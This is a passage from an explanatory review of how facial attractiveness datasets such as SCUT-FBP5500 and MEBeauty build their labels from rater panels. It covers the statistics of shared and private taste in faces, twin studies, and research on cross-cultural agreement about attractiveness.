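| LiveBeauty | 10,000 Asian livestreamers | 20 | 20 | 14 women, 6 men |
| KurdFace-1000 | 1,000 photographs of Kurdish people | 5 | 5 | Kurdish, aged 25 to 45 |

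### SCUT-FBP5500

Liang and colleagues at South China University of Technology collected photographs of 2,000 Asian women, 2,000 Asian men, 750 Caucasian women and 750 Caucasian men, mostly from the internet. The people are aged 15 to 60 and face the camera with neutral expressions.

The 60 volunteers covered a much narrower age range than the faces they rated. They were between 18 and 27 years old, with an average age of 21.6, so even the faces of 60-year-olds were rated only by people aged 27 or younger. Liang and colleagues do not give the volunteers' ethnicity when describing the rating process, but they refer to "male and female Asian labelers" in their analysis.

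Each volunteer scored every face on a website, for a total of 330,000 scores. About 10% of the faces appeared twice to check consistency. If the correlation between a volunteer's first and second scores was below 0.7, the volunteer had to rate again. (Liang and colleagues describe this as a rule for individual faces, but a correlation needs more than one pair of scores.) The check compares each volunteer's scores only with that volunteer's own, so someone with unusual but stable tastes passes it.

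Later papers disagree about whether 60 raters is a lot. *VM-BeautyNet* says that having so many makes the scores "statistically robust" and reduces the influence of individual taste. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a study of AI-generated faces, lists "only 60 raters" as one way the dataset is narrow. Sixty is enough to make the average precise. The scores for one face typically have a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.7, so the standard error of the average is about 0.08 (0.65 divided by the square root of 60). Another 60 volunteers from the same population would therefore usually produce almost the same label. How well that label represents anyone else's taste depends on who the volunteers were, and adding thousands more young people like them would not make it more representative.

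The volunteers rated the four subsets separately, which makes scores hard to compare between ethnic groups. People who score a long series of similar things tend to judge each one against the rest of the series. A volunteer who is looking only at Caucasian men may use 3 for a middling Caucasian man, and later use 3 for a middling Asian woman, even if the volunteer finds the second face more attractive. Let $q_i$ be the mean rating that face $i$ would get if the panel saw all 5,500 faces in one mixed series, and let $c_g$ be the shift that comes from rating group $g$ by itself. Then

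$$y_i = q_i + c_{g(i)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar{y}_g = \bar{q}_g + c_g$$

where $g(i)$ is the group of face $i$ and the bars stand for group averages.

Suppose the volunteers would give the Asian women an average of 3.3 and the Caucasian men 2.8 if they rated both groups in a mixed series. If they instead centre each separate series on 3, the scores shift by −0.3 and +0.2, both groups average 3.0, and the difference in the panel's opinion disappears from the labels. Other shifts could create a difference where the panel had no preference. Liang and colleagues did not measure such shifts, and nobody can recover them from the scores, because no face appeared in more than one series. They could have estimated the shifts by including a few of the same faces in all four series. Comparisons within one subset are unaffected, because the shift is the same for every face in it.

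The choice of photographs causes a similar problem. For the earlier SCUT-FBP dataset, Xie and colleagues included a higher share of beautiful faces than the general population has, to help the network learn. As a result, the labels have a small extra peak around 4.5. If the pictures of one ethnic group are more glamorous than those of another, that group's average label will be higher even if the raters have no preference between the groups. The sources differed in SCUT-FBP5500, where some of the Asian faces came from the DataTang collection and some of the Caucasian ones from the 10k US Adult Faces database.

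A gap between the average labels of Asian and Caucasian faces reflects the panel's taste, as well as which pictures were selected and how the volunteers used the scale. A network trained on the whole dataset treats the labels as a single scale and will reproduce the gap whatever caused it.

### MEBeauty

MEBeauty has a wider range of faces and a more varied panel of raters. Lebedeva and colleagues count 2,550 faces: 1,000 Caucasian, 350 Asian, and 300 each Black, Indian, Hispanic and Middle Eastern. The photographs vary in pose, lighting and expression. They include 197 children under 14, whom the raters scored on the same scale as the adults, from 1 (not attractive) to 10 (very attractive). Ibrahem and Abdulazeez included no minors in KurdFace-1000.

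The 2022 paper reports 360 raters of various ages and ethnicities, who took part through an Amazon cloud service. The *MEBeauty* re-release has the same photographs and ratings, minus duplicates and unusable files, but lists 593 people who rated attractiveness. The 360 may include only the people whose ratings could be used in the 2022 experiments. The 593 raters gave 68,868 ratings, an average of about 116 each. The new training, validation and test sets contain 2,462 images, so each face has about 28 ratings on average.

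Each image in MEBeauty received about 28 ratings. *Analysis of Bias in Deep Learning Facial Beauty Regressors* gives the number as about 300, but that is close to the size of the whole panel as first reported. Lebedeva and colleagues found that individual scores typically lie about two points from a face's average. With 28 ratings, the chance variation in the mean is therefore about 2/√28 = 0.38 points, or 4% of the range from 1 to 10. The corresponding figure for SCUT-FBP5500 is 2%, so MEBeauty's labels are only about half as precise, even though it has ten times as many raters.

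A larger panel can offer variety, provided that users of the data know who is in it. The 2022 paper charts the raters' ages and ethnic groups. The re-release has fields for each rater's gender, ethnicity and age band, but these are empty for most raters. A researcher who wants to know whether Black and Caucasian raters scored the same faces differently can therefore use only the minority of raters whose ethnicity is recorded, and they may not resemble the rest.

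Lebedeva warns users of the re-release that a model trained on it learns only these raters' preferences, but the public files do not show who most of the raters were. Hamel and Busch found that their models' errors differed by ethnicity, and they name a lack of demographic balance and transparency among raters as a likely source. They did not test this explanation, and it would be difficult to test on MEBeauty without knowing who most of the raters were.

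Other projects have recorded more about their raters. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) uses the Face Research Lab London Set, for which 2,513 people rated 102 faces and gave their sex, age and sexual orientation. Women made up 61.8% of the raters, and the raters' average age was 26.7. The set has too few faces to train a network, but it shows that researchers can collect basic facts about raters even when the panel is very large.

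### Small and specialised panels

Some researchers choose a narrow panel on purpose. For KurdFace-1000, Ibrahem and Abdulazeez gathered 1,000 photographs from the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, half of men and half of women. They asked five Kurdish adults to score the photographs from 1 to 5, without guidelines on symmetry, proportions or skin. They wanted a local standard and acknowledge that the scores may not apply to other populations. They say the panel included both men and women but did not document how many of each.

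Five raters are very few, even for measuring a local standard of beauty. If one rater changes a score by two points, the face's label moves by 0.4, compared with 0.03 in a panel of 60. Five people also cannot represent the range of opinion among Kurdish adults, however closely they agree. The dataset is not public, for reasons of privacy and local culture, so other researchers cannot have a second Kurdish panel rate the same faces.

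Li and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, recruited 14 women and 6 men to rate the faces in LiveBeauty because that was roughly the gender ratio among the streaming platform's customers. They do not mention matching the panel to the customers in age or region. Each person rated all 10,000 faces on the same model of phone, with ten seconds for each picture. The 200 sessions, at no more than five a day, must have taken at least 40 days.

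Li and colleagues also had a rule for rejecting unreliable raters, those whose scores had a Spearman correlation below 0.75 with the rest of the panel's or included more than 2% outliers, but all 20 raters passed. The same rule could remove much of the variety from a more varied panel. In MEBeauty, the average Pearson correlation between one rater's scores and the mean is 0.62 for women's faces and 0.54 for men's. The two kinds of correlation are not identical, but a typical MEBeauty rater would probably fail. Some of these raters may have been careless, and others may simply have had different tastes. Measuring agreement with the majority cannot distinguish between these explanations, unlike repeating faces, as was done for SCUT-FBP5500. Xie and colleagues also removed ratings they considered erroneous from SCUT-FBP, but they do not explain how they identified them.

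The 10k US Adult Faces database contains 10,168 photographs of American adults. According to Liu and colleagues, 2,222 of the photographs have attractiveness ratings, and 12 respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated each one. If these respondents disagreed about as much as the SCUT-FBP5500 volunteers, the chance variation in a label would be about 0.19 points, more than twice that in a SCUT-FBP5500 label. Liang and colleagues took some of the Caucasian faces in SCUT-FBP5500 from this database, so the same photograph could have one label from 12 Mechanical Turk respondents and another from 60 young Asian volunteers.

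Published descriptions of the older Hot-or-Not dataset differ on the ethnicity of the women in the photographs. Lebedeva et al. and Li et al. list them as Caucasian. According to *Uncertainty-oriented Order Learning for Facial Beauty Prediction*, they are between 18 and 40 years old, and the collection had no restriction on race. A 2025 review, *A Comprehensive Review of Facial Beauty Prediction Using Multi-Task Learning*, lists their ethnicity as diverse. Anyone using the dataset to study ethnic bias would have to check the photographs.

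The same review describes a dataset of 1,430 short TikTok videos. Its creators used likes, comments and forwards as signs of attractiveness instead of recruiting a panel of raters. Viewers may have liked a clip for the performance or the music, and the platform's recommendations influenced who saw it. These labels are easy to collect, but it is difficult to tell whose opinions they represent, or which quality those opinions are about.

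### Turning many ratings into one label

Even with the photographs and raters settled, researchers have to decide how to combine the scores. Most take the panel mean. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MetaFBP*, a method for predicting individual users' tastes, use the mode instead for the part of the model that represents shared taste. The mode is the score that the largest number of raters chose:

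$$y_i^{\text{mode}} = \arg\max_{c}\ \sum_{j=1}^{m} \delta(r_{ij}=c)$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 if rater $j$ gave face $i$ the score $c$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for each score. Lin and colleagues consider the mode more representative of common taste than the mean because the mode "does not take into account the opinions of minorities".

If the aim is to find out what most raters have in common, leaving out a few eccentric scores makes sense. But the most popular score need not have a majority behind it. In this invented example, 60 raters judge two faces:

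| Face | Raters giving 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 22 | 0 | 19 | 19 | 3.58 | 2 |
| Q | 0 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 2.67 | 3 |

The mean puts face P almost a full point above face Q, but the mode reverses the order. For P, the mode discards the ratings of 38 of the 60 raters, and all 38 found the face attractive. Lin and colleagues observe that ratings of a face usually follow a bell-shaped curve. The mean and the mode are then close, so the choice between them matters most for faces that divide the raters. If raters divide by ethnicity or age, the mode can leave a whole group's taste out of the label.

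Like Lin and colleagues, Liu and colleagues scored each face by its most common rating in Beauty 799, a set of 799 women's faces that 25 volunteers rated on a three-point scale. For the US set, they used average ratings. They then standardised the scores, so that an average face got 0 in both sets, and merged the two. But 390 of the 799 women were celebrities, including film stars and Miss Universe contestants, while the US set shows ordinary American adults. The average faces in the two sets are probably not equally attractive to most people, but the merged data gives them the same score.

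The panel mean has its own weakness when different people rate different faces. Some raters are generous and others strict, so a face's label partly depends on which of them happened to see it. A standard way to describe this is an additive model:

$$r_{ij} = \mu + q_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

In this model, $\mu$ is the overall average and $q_i$ is the amount by which face $i$ lies above or below it. The term $b_j$ is rater $j$'s leniency, positive for a generous rater and negative for a strict one, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever remains, including private taste and chance. If $J_i$ is the set of $m_i$ people who rated face $i$, the plain mean is

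$$y_i = \mu + q_i + \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j\in J_i} b_j + \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j\in J_i} e_{ij}$$

The third term is the problem, because it depends on who rated the face. The corrected label subtracts each rater's estimated leniency $\hat{b}_j$ before averaging:

$$y_i^{\text{corr}} = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j\in J_i}\left(r_{ij}-\hat{b}_j\right)$$

One way to estimate leniency is to start with each face's mean score and calculate how far each rater's scores lie, on average, above or below the means of the faces that person rated. Subtracting these differences from the raters' scores gives better estimates for the faces, which give better estimates of leniency, and the calculation repeats until the estimates barely change. This works only if the sets of faces people rated overlap enough. If one group of raters had seen only Asian faces and another only Caucasian ones, a difference between the groups'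 scores could come from the faces or from the raters, and the model could not separate the two.

Suppose the people who rated face A generally give scores 1.0 point above average, and those who rated face B generally give scores 0.6 below. The mean ratings are 7.0 for A and 6.2 for B. Correcting for these tendencies gives A 6.0 and B 6.8, so B now ranks higher.

According to Lebedeva's written description, the default label in the *MEBeauty* re-release removes rater leniency before averaging and keeps every rater. For a single face, the corrected label and the plain mean can differ by up to 1.2 points, more than the typical error of about 1.0 point that Hamel and Busch's model made on MEBeauty test faces. One version of the dataset still includes the plain mean, and Lebedeva asks researchers to state which score they used. The same correction would change nothing in SCUT-FBP5500, because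 the same 60 people rated every face and their average leniency affects all the labels equally.

Correcting for leniency leaves most differences in taste in place, but how much it removes depends on which faces each rater saw. Suppose a MEBeauty rater scores Black faces one point lower than other people do and agrees with them about all other faces. If this person rated 100 faces, 12 of them Black, the average difference is −0.12. The correction adds 0.12 to all 100 scores, so the one-point penalty on Black faces relative to the others remains. If the same person had rated only Black faces, the correction would add a full point to every score and remove the penalty as if it were general strictness.

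Comparisons avoid leniency, since someone who picks the more attractive of two faces never uses a scale. Gray and colleagues collected the Hot-or-Not data in this way. Gerlach, Danner and colleagues (2020), in *Who Loves Virtue as much as He Loves Beauty?*, also used comparisons and converted them to scores with the Elo system from chess, in which the winner of each pairing gains points from the loser and gains more for beating a higher-rated opponent. They used only women's faces because they thought it would be too hard for raters to compare a man's face with a woman's. The scores still depend on the preferences of the people making the comparisons, so who is on the panel matters just as much.

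### How the mix of raters can reverse a ranking

Consider two faces, K and L, and two groups of raters who disagree about them. The first group gives K an average of 4.0 and L an average of 3.0. The second gives K 2.5 and L 3.2. If a share $w$ of the panel belongs to the first group, the labels are

$$y_K = 4.0w + 2.5(1-w) = 2.5 + 1.5w$$

$$y_L = 3.0w + 3.2(1-w) = 3.2 - 0.2w$$

For a panel of 60, this gives:

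| Raters from first group | Raters from second group | Label of K | Label of L | Higher label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | 3.63 | 3.05 | K |
| 25 | 35 | 3.13 | 3.12 | K |
| 24 | 36 | 3.10 | 3.12 | L |
| 15 | 45 | 2.88 | 3.15 | L |

Each rater's scores stay the same throughout the table, and only the mix of raters changes. The ranking of the two faces reverses when the first group's share falls below 0.7/1.7, or about 41%, and near that threshold replacing a single rater is enough to reverse it. A larger panel would not stop the ranking from depending on the mix, since 6,000 raters in the same proportions would produce the same labels as 60. Correcting for leniency would not help either, because everyone rates both faces and the correction shifts both labels by the same amount.

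Changing the mix of raters can reverse the order of two faces only if the groups disagree about which is more attractive. If both groups prefer the same face, any mix of them will too, and only the size of the gap between the scores will change. How much a panel's composition matters in practice therefore depends on how often groups of people rank faces differently.

Some evidence suggests that raters from different countries judge faces differently. Gerlach and colleagues had students in China and Germany rate women's faces from SCUT-FBP5500. On average, the Chinese students rated the Asian women higher, while the German students rated the Caucasian women higher. The paper shows these averages in graphs, without a statistical test. Both panels rated photographs from the same dataset, so a developer who used only one panel's ratings would have determined, by the choice of panel, which ethnic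 group ranked higher in the model's training data.

Researchers sometimes have ratings from two panels and must choose between them. The Chicago Face Database, which psychologists use widely, includes 142 people photographed in India, with ratings from both Indian and American raters. *What is beautiful is still good*, a study of beauty filters, used only the American ratings to keep the scores consistent with those of the other photographs in the database, so Indian raters had no influence on the scores of the Indian faces.

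## How much do people agree about who is attractive?

Average ratings from two groups of people can agree almost perfectly even when the individuals in those groups do not. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016), 95 young women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, rated 100 men's faces. About half of the women went by their own taste, and the rest guessed how attractive other people would find each face. The two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.98, but the average correlation between two individual women was only 0.48 to 0.58, depending on the group and session. Averaging over dozens of women cancelled out most of their individual differences.

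Psychologists usually report agreement as Cronbach's alpha, which measures how reliable an average is. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once more*, argued that experts had misread high alphas as evidence that people largely share their standards of beauty. If the average correlation between two raters is $r$ and their ratings are about equally spread out, alpha for $m$ raters is

$$R_m = \frac{m\,r}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

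This is the Spearman–Brown formula. $R_m$ rises towards 1 as the panel grows, even if its members agree only weakly. With 80 raters, a correlation of 0.10 is enough for an alpha of 0.90. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) cite this example from Hönekopp in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*. They also asked ten students how much the people in a set of photographs looked like the student's own mother or father. The students had no reason to agree, and their answers for unfamiliar faces had an average correlation of only 0.08. Alpha was still 0.48, and with 80 students it would have been about 0.87.

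### Shared taste, private taste and chance

Raters can disagree about a face because their tastes differ or because one of them was inattentive. A single set of ratings cannot separate these causes, but a second set from the same people can. The additive model for ratings then gets one more term:

$$r_{ijt} = \mu + q_i + b_j + p_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

As before, $\mu$ is the overall average, $q_i$ is the general appeal of face $i$, and $b_j$ is the leniency of rater $j$. The new term $p_{ij}$ is the interaction between rater and face, which is how much more or less rater $j$ likes face $i$ on both occasions than the other terms predict. Whatever changes between the two occasions goes into $\varepsilon_{ijt}$.

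Each term has a variance, which measures how much it differs from face to face or rater to rater. The variance of $q_i$, written $V_F$, represents shared taste, and the variance of $p_{ij}$, written $V_{RF}$, represents private taste. Hönekopp's beholder index is the private part as a fraction of the two together. A second version adds the variance in leniency, $V_R$:

$$b_1 = \frac{V_{RF}}{V_{RF}+V_F} \qquad\qquad b_2 = \frac{V_{RF}+V_R}{V_{RF}+V_R+V_F}$$

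An index of 0 means that all stable taste is shared, and 1 means that all of it is private. Ratings alone don't show which version of the index is right, because a rater who gives high scores may find people more attractive than other raters do or may just prefer high numbers. Leniency doesn't change the order in which a rater ranks the faces, so $b_1$ is the better measure of disagreement about that order.

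The women in Vienna returned after a week and rated everything again, on a scale from 1 to 7. For the group who went by their own taste, the variance in the ratings of faces divided as follows:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Face (shared taste) | 1.179 | 44.7% |
| Rater and face together (private taste) | 0.677 | 25.7% |
| Rater (leniency) | 0.260 | 9.9% |
| Differences between sessions | 0.040 | 1.5% |
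| Chance | 0.480 | 18.2% |

This gives $b_1$ = 0.677/(0.677 + 1.179) = 0.36 and $b_2$ = 0.44. For abstract paintings, rated by the same women, $b_1$ was 0.74. People therefore share much more of their taste in faces than in abstract art.

The instructions mattered too. Among the women who guessed other people's taste, $b_1$ for faces fell to 0.27 and the average rating rose from 2.97 to 3.79. Anyone building a dataset should therefore decide whether to ask raters for their own taste or for their guess at other people's. The choice hardly affects the order of the averages, given the correlation of 0.98, but it could shift the labels by most of a point.

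The variances also explain the correlations. If $V_E$ is the variance due to chance, the correlation between two raters, and that between one rater's first and second ratings, are approximately

$$r_{\text{between}} = \frac{V_F}{V_F+V_{RF}+V_E} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{self}} = \frac{V_F+V_{RF}}{V_F+V_{RF}+V_E}$$

With the values in the table, these come to 0.50 and 0.79. Because the women agreed only imperfectly with themselves, 0.50 should be judged against 0.79 rather than 1. The ratio 0.50/0.79 is about 0.64, which is the shared part, or $1-b_1$.

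### Why estimates of the shared part differ

Hönekopp concluded from three experiments that private taste is about as powerful as shared taste. According to Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov (2022), in *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, shared taste made up about 33% of all the variance in his ratings. Private taste made up 26%, or 45% with leniency included. Kramer and colleagues give his first experiment a $b_1$ of 0.49. (*Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* attributes a split of roughly 60% shared to 40% private to both Hönekopp and Leder and colleagues. That fits the Vienna study, but not Hönekopp's own conclusion.)

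Kramer and colleagues found a lower index. Ten students in York rated photographs of 200 celebrities for attractiveness, scoring each photograph twice in one sitting. Half of the celebrities were famous only in other countries, so the students didn't know them. The index $b_1$ was 0.31 for the unknown faces and 0.42 for the familiar ones. Neither figure is precise, because there were only ten raters.

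Kramer and colleagues suspect that the choice of faces explains much of the difference between their result and Hönekopp's. He used faces aged 16 to 37, while theirs ranged from about 20 to 70, and students tend to agree that older faces are less attractive. A wider range of faces increases $V_F$ even if nobody's taste changes. Suppose that for a set of young faces $V_F$ and $V_{RF}$ are both 0.60, so $b_1$ is 0.50. A researcher then replaces half of them with older faces that vary as much among themselves but that every rater scores one point lower. The gap between the two halves adds 0.25 to $V_F$, and $b_1$ falls to 0.60/1.45 = 0.41, even though the raters disagree about the young faces as much as before.

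Obvious differences between faces can account for most of the agreement between raters. *An Adult Developmental Approach to Perceived Facial Attractiveness and Distinctiveness* (2018) analyses 134,942 ratings of faces that varied in age, gender and expression. The standard deviation between faces fell from 9.3 points to 5.5 once the statistical model accounted for these properties and some characteristics of the raters, which is a drop of about 65% in variance. Much of what raters agreed on was therefore that young, female or smiling faces are more attractive than old, male or disgusted ones.

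Albohn, Martinez and Todorov (2024), in *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, likewise found that more diverse face images increase the shared part of social judgements. In a 2023 version of the study, they also reported that yes-or-no answers produce more shared variance than rating scales. The proportions of shared and private taste therefore depend on the faces and the question, and a percentage means little without a description of both. Leder and colleagues took half their faces from the top half of a preliminary rating and half from the bottom, because Hönekopp had warned that very similar faces could exaggerate private taste.

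In the same way, a facial beauty prediction model scores higher when the test faces are more varied. On a test set with ages from 15 to 60, its predictions can correlate better with human ratings because it recognises age, even if it is poor at predicting which of two 25-year-olds people will rate as more attractive.

Researchers also define agreement differently. According to Medical News Today, a widely reported 2015 study led by Laura Germine and Jeremy Wilmer estimated that two people agree about attractiveness roughly half the time, or 48% after an adjustment for raters' inconsistency with themselves. Germine and Wilmer squared the correlations between raters, averaged them, and divided by the average squared correlation of raters with themselves, so the 48% is not the percentage of faces on which people agree. Squaring makes the shared part look smaller. On the Vienna ratings, this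 method would give about 0.50²/0.79², or 40% shared, where the beholder index gives 64%. Conversely, 48% on their measure becomes roughly √0.48 = 0.69 shared on the beholder index, or a $b_1$ near 0.31. The conversion is approximate, because an average of squares is not the square of an average, but it removes most of the apparent conflict between "half" and "almost two thirds".

### Does private taste come from genes or experience?

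Germine and Wilmer first tested more than 35,000 volunteers online, as Wellesley College's *New Study Shows Opinions About Beauty Are Shaped By Past Experiences* (2015) describes. They then had twins rate 200 faces. Identical twins have virtually the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic differences found in a population. If genes influence a trait, identical twins should therefore be more alike. With correlations of $r_I$ for identical and $r_F$ for fraternal twins, a simple estimate is

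$$h^2 = 2(r_I-r_F) \qquad\quad c^2 = 2r_F-r_I \qquad\quad e^2 = 1-r_I$$

Here $h^2$ is heritability, the part of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences. The part due to an environment the twins share, such as their childhood home, is $c^2$, and $e^2$ is the part due to whatever is unique to each twin. Correlations of 0.22 and 0.11, for example, would give 22%, 0% and 78%. Germine and colleagues fitted a more elaborate model and estimated heritability at 22%. They attributed 78% to each person's unique environment, as the New Statesman (2015) reported. (The same article says that twins agreed with each other 48% of the time, but that figure describes unrelated participants.)

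The 78% includes measurement error as well as experience, because $e^2$ covers both. Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024) also point out, in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, that the original score was very close to a measure of how typical someone's taste is, meaning how closely their ratings follow the average of everyone else's. Two people can be equally typical and still disagree. If one rates bearded men above their average scores and the other rates them below by the same amount, both may follow the average equally well despite having opposite tastes in beards.

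Bignardi and colleagues therefore reanalysed the ratings from 1,115 identical and 432 fraternal twins by comparing the two members of each pair directly. Averaged over faces, scenes and abstract images, the correlation within a pair was 0.64 for identical twins, 0.60 for fraternal twins and 0.54 for unrelated people of the same sex and similar age. For faces alone, the difference between identical and fraternal twins could have been chance (p = 0.09), but it was clear in a second sample of 1,231 twins. Genes thus seem to have only a small effect on which faces a person prefers. They matter more for how typical a person's taste in faces is, which was 33% heritable in the first sample and 31% in the second. The average rating a person gives to faces, which is close to what the additive model calls leniency, was 41% heritable in the first sample and 32% in the second.

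These results support the original conclusion that private taste comes mostly from experience, though they do not show which experiences matter. The twins were adults, with an average age of 45 in the first sample. Bignardi and colleagues think a shared home may influence taste most while people live in it, and less in adulthood. Bronstad and Russell found in 2007 that close relations agree more about faces than strangers do, according to Mind Hacks' *Social influences on the beautiful face* (2008). Shared experience could explain that, but people may also choose friends and partners whose tastes resemble their own.

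Twin studies cannot show whether shared tastes are inherited or learned, because they examine only differences between people. A preference that everyone in the sample has does not contribute to those differences.

### What a panel mean reveals about one person

In the Face Research Lab London Set, average ratings are reliable even though individual raters agree only modestly. The set has roughly 2,500 raters, and *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* reports an average Spearman rank correlation of 0.35 between any two of them. A stricter measure, which also counts one rater's consistently higher scores as disagreement, was 0.27. Agreement was lower than in the Vienna study, perhaps because Leder and colleagues chose faces that varied widely in attractiveness and used only young women as raters.

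By the Spearman–Brown formula, the mean of 60 such raters has a reliability of

$$R_{60} = \frac{60\times 0.35}{1+59\times 0.35} = \frac{21}{21.65} = 0.97$$

A second panel of 60 people from the same population would therefore produce averages that correlate with the first panel's at about 0.97. For a person outside the panel, the expected correlation with its mean is $\sqrt{r\,R_m}$. As the panel grows, $R_m$ approaches 1 and this correlation approaches $\sqrt{r}$, which for the London Set is √0.35 = 0.59:

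| Raters averaged | Reliability of their mean | Correlation of the mean with one other person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| 60 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| 2,500 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

When the researchers correlated each rater's scores with the mean of all the others, the observed average correlation was also 0.59. Going from 60 raters to 2,500 makes the mean almost perfectly reliable but barely improves how well it predicts any one person's opinion.

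A model trained on panel means inherits this limit. The better networks reach a correlation of about 0.92 with the panel mean on SCUT-FBP5500. If a model did as well with a large panel that agreed only as much as the London raters, its expected correlation with one person would be

$$0.92 \times \sqrt{0.35} = 0.54$$

This assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to that person's private taste. A model that overrates heavy makeup will predict ratings somewhat better for someone who likes it, and worse for someone who dislikes it. The result also depends on the raters and faces. If two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.50, as in Vienna, the same model would reach 0.65.

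Correlations are hard to picture, but they translate into choices between two faces. If the scores follow normal curves, two sets of scores with correlation $r$ put a random pair of faces in the same order with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

where the arcsine is in radians. Two London raters would thus agree on the more attractive face in about 61% of pairs, when coin-tossing would give 50%. The model would match the panel mean in 87% of pairs but one person in only 68%. That is still better than another rater picked at random would do, since the model has learned from an average. Even a model that predicted the panel mean perfectly would match one person in just 70% of pairs, so an improvement of 0.01 on the benchmark makes almost no difference to an individual user.

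All these figures for one person are averages over many people. A correlation of 0.35 between the typical pair of raters could arise because each rater has independent quirks of taste, or because the raters fall into groups with different standards. If they fall into groups, the panel's mean rating would match the tastes of the largest group fairly well but could match everyone else's poorly.

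## Do beauty judgements differ between cultures?

Culture is one of many lines along which raters could fall into groups with different standards, and psychologists have studied it closely. In a 2000 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many earlier studies, Judith Langlois and colleagues concluded that "raters agree about who is and is not attractive", across cultures as well as within them. This challenged the older view, which goes back at least to Charles Darwin's writing in 1871, that each culture has its own idea of beauty.

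Coetzee, Greeff and colleagues (2014) point out in *Cross-Cultural Agreement in Facial Attractiveness Preferences* that most of the adult studies used to show agreement across cultures compared ethnic groups living in a single country. Such groups see many of the same faces, films and advertisements, so their agreement is poor evidence that people on different continents would agree.

### Correlations between countries

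Coetzee and colleagues compared White students at the University of St Andrews in Scotland with Black students at the University of Pretoria in South Africa. The 226 raters scored photographs of 83 Scottish and 96 South African students on a seven-point scale. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.62 across all the faces, 0.75 for the Scottish faces and 0.49 for the South African faces. By the arcsine formula for pairs of faces, the two groups would pick the same face as more attractive in about 77% of Scottish pairs and 66% of South African pairs.

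Chance variation in the averages does not explain the lower figure. If two sets of averages have reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$, the correlation they would have without chance is roughly

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{R_1R_2}}$$

Cronbach's alpha was above 0.92 for every group of raters, so the correction raises 0.49 to 0.53 at most.

Other comparisons have given similar results. Coetzee and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.64 between Americans and Koreans, and an average of 0.64 among Americans, Brazilians and Russians. *Cultural and Gender Influences on Facial Attractiveness* (Sano and Kawabata, 2025) reports a lower correlation, 0.47, between the average ratings of online survey panels in Japan and the United States. The panels rated 160 photographs from the Chicago Face Database, 20 for each sex in four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latino and White). Part of the shortfall is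 probably chance. In a companion experiment, the averages of Japanese men and Japanese women correlated at only 0.61, which by the Spearman–Brown formula implies a reliability of about 0.75 for the whole Japanese panel. Correcting for that would give a correlation between the countries of roughly 0.55 to 0.6, depending on how reliable the American averages were.

Both sides of the debate can cite these numbers. The correlations are far above zero, so raters on different continents agree a good deal about who is attractive. But agreement falls much more when the second panel comes from another country than when it comes from the same one. Alphas above 0.92 mean that a second panel of similar students from Pretoria would have agreed with the first at about that level, and the two groups of women in Vienna reached 0.98.

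### Averageness, femininity and symmetry

A correlation does not show which features the raters agree about. Evolutionary psychologists have focused on three: averageness (closeness to the typical face of a population), symmetry, and sexual dimorphism (the differences in shape between typical male and female faces).

Kleisner, Tureček and colleagues (2024), in *Distinctiveness and femininity, rather than symmetry and masculinity, affect facial attractiveness across the world*, tested all three together. They marked 72 points on each of 1,550 photographs from Brazil, Cameroon, Colombia, Czechia, India, Namibia, Romania, Turkey, the United Kingdom and Vietnam. After bringing all the faces to the same size and position, they measured how distinctive each one was:

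$$D_i = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{72}\lVert x_{ik}-\bar{x}_k\rVert^2}$$

Here $x_{ik}$ is the position of point $k$ on face $i$, and $\bar{x}_k$ is its average position among people of the same sex in the same country. Asymmetry was the same kind of distance, but between a face and its mirror image. They measured femininity and masculinity by the face's position on the line from the average male shape to the average female shape. The attractiveness score was the mean rating by people of the opposite sex from the same culture.

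Distinctive male and female faces got lower ratings in all ten countries. Women with more feminine faces got higher ratings (an estimated effect of 0.24), while masculinity in men's faces had almost no effect (−0.03). Asymmetry had no effect. Raters in some countries gave much higher ratings than raters in others, but the effects of the three features hardly varied between countries.

The study by Kleisner and colleagues is the best evidence for a shared rule, though people who follow the same rule may still prefer different faces. They had raters in each country judge faces from that country, and measured distinctiveness as distance from that country's average face. A face close to the Vietnamese average is some way from the Namibian one, so Vietnamese and Namibian raters who both like average faces could disagree about it. The three features also leave most of the variation in ratings unexplained.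 The whole model explained 33%, including differences in how generously raters in each country scored.

*Perceived attractiveness of Czech faces across 10 cultures* (Kočnar, Saribay and Kleisner, 2019) had raters in every culture judge the same Czech faces rather than local ones. Averageness had a significant effect on attractiveness ratings in only six of the ten cultures. For women's faces, it had no significant effect in Cameroon, Namibia or India, although it did when people in those countries judged local faces. The non-significant results could come from having too few raters or faces, but they would also be expected if people learn what an average face looks like from the faces around them.

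Femininity in Czech women's faces mattered to raters in every country studied except India. It also made no significant difference to ratings of Vietnamese women in a study that Lee et al. (2025) describe in *Further evidence that averageness and femininity rather than symmetry and masculinity*, although averageness went with higher ratings for both sexes. Raters in several countries, including Estonia, Sweden and Turkey, preferred Czech men with more feminine faces. Dolan (2025), in *New attractiveness research reveals surprising preference for femininity in men's faces*, summarises another study in which cultural background and sexual orientation both influenced preferences, but hardly anyone preferred masculine men.

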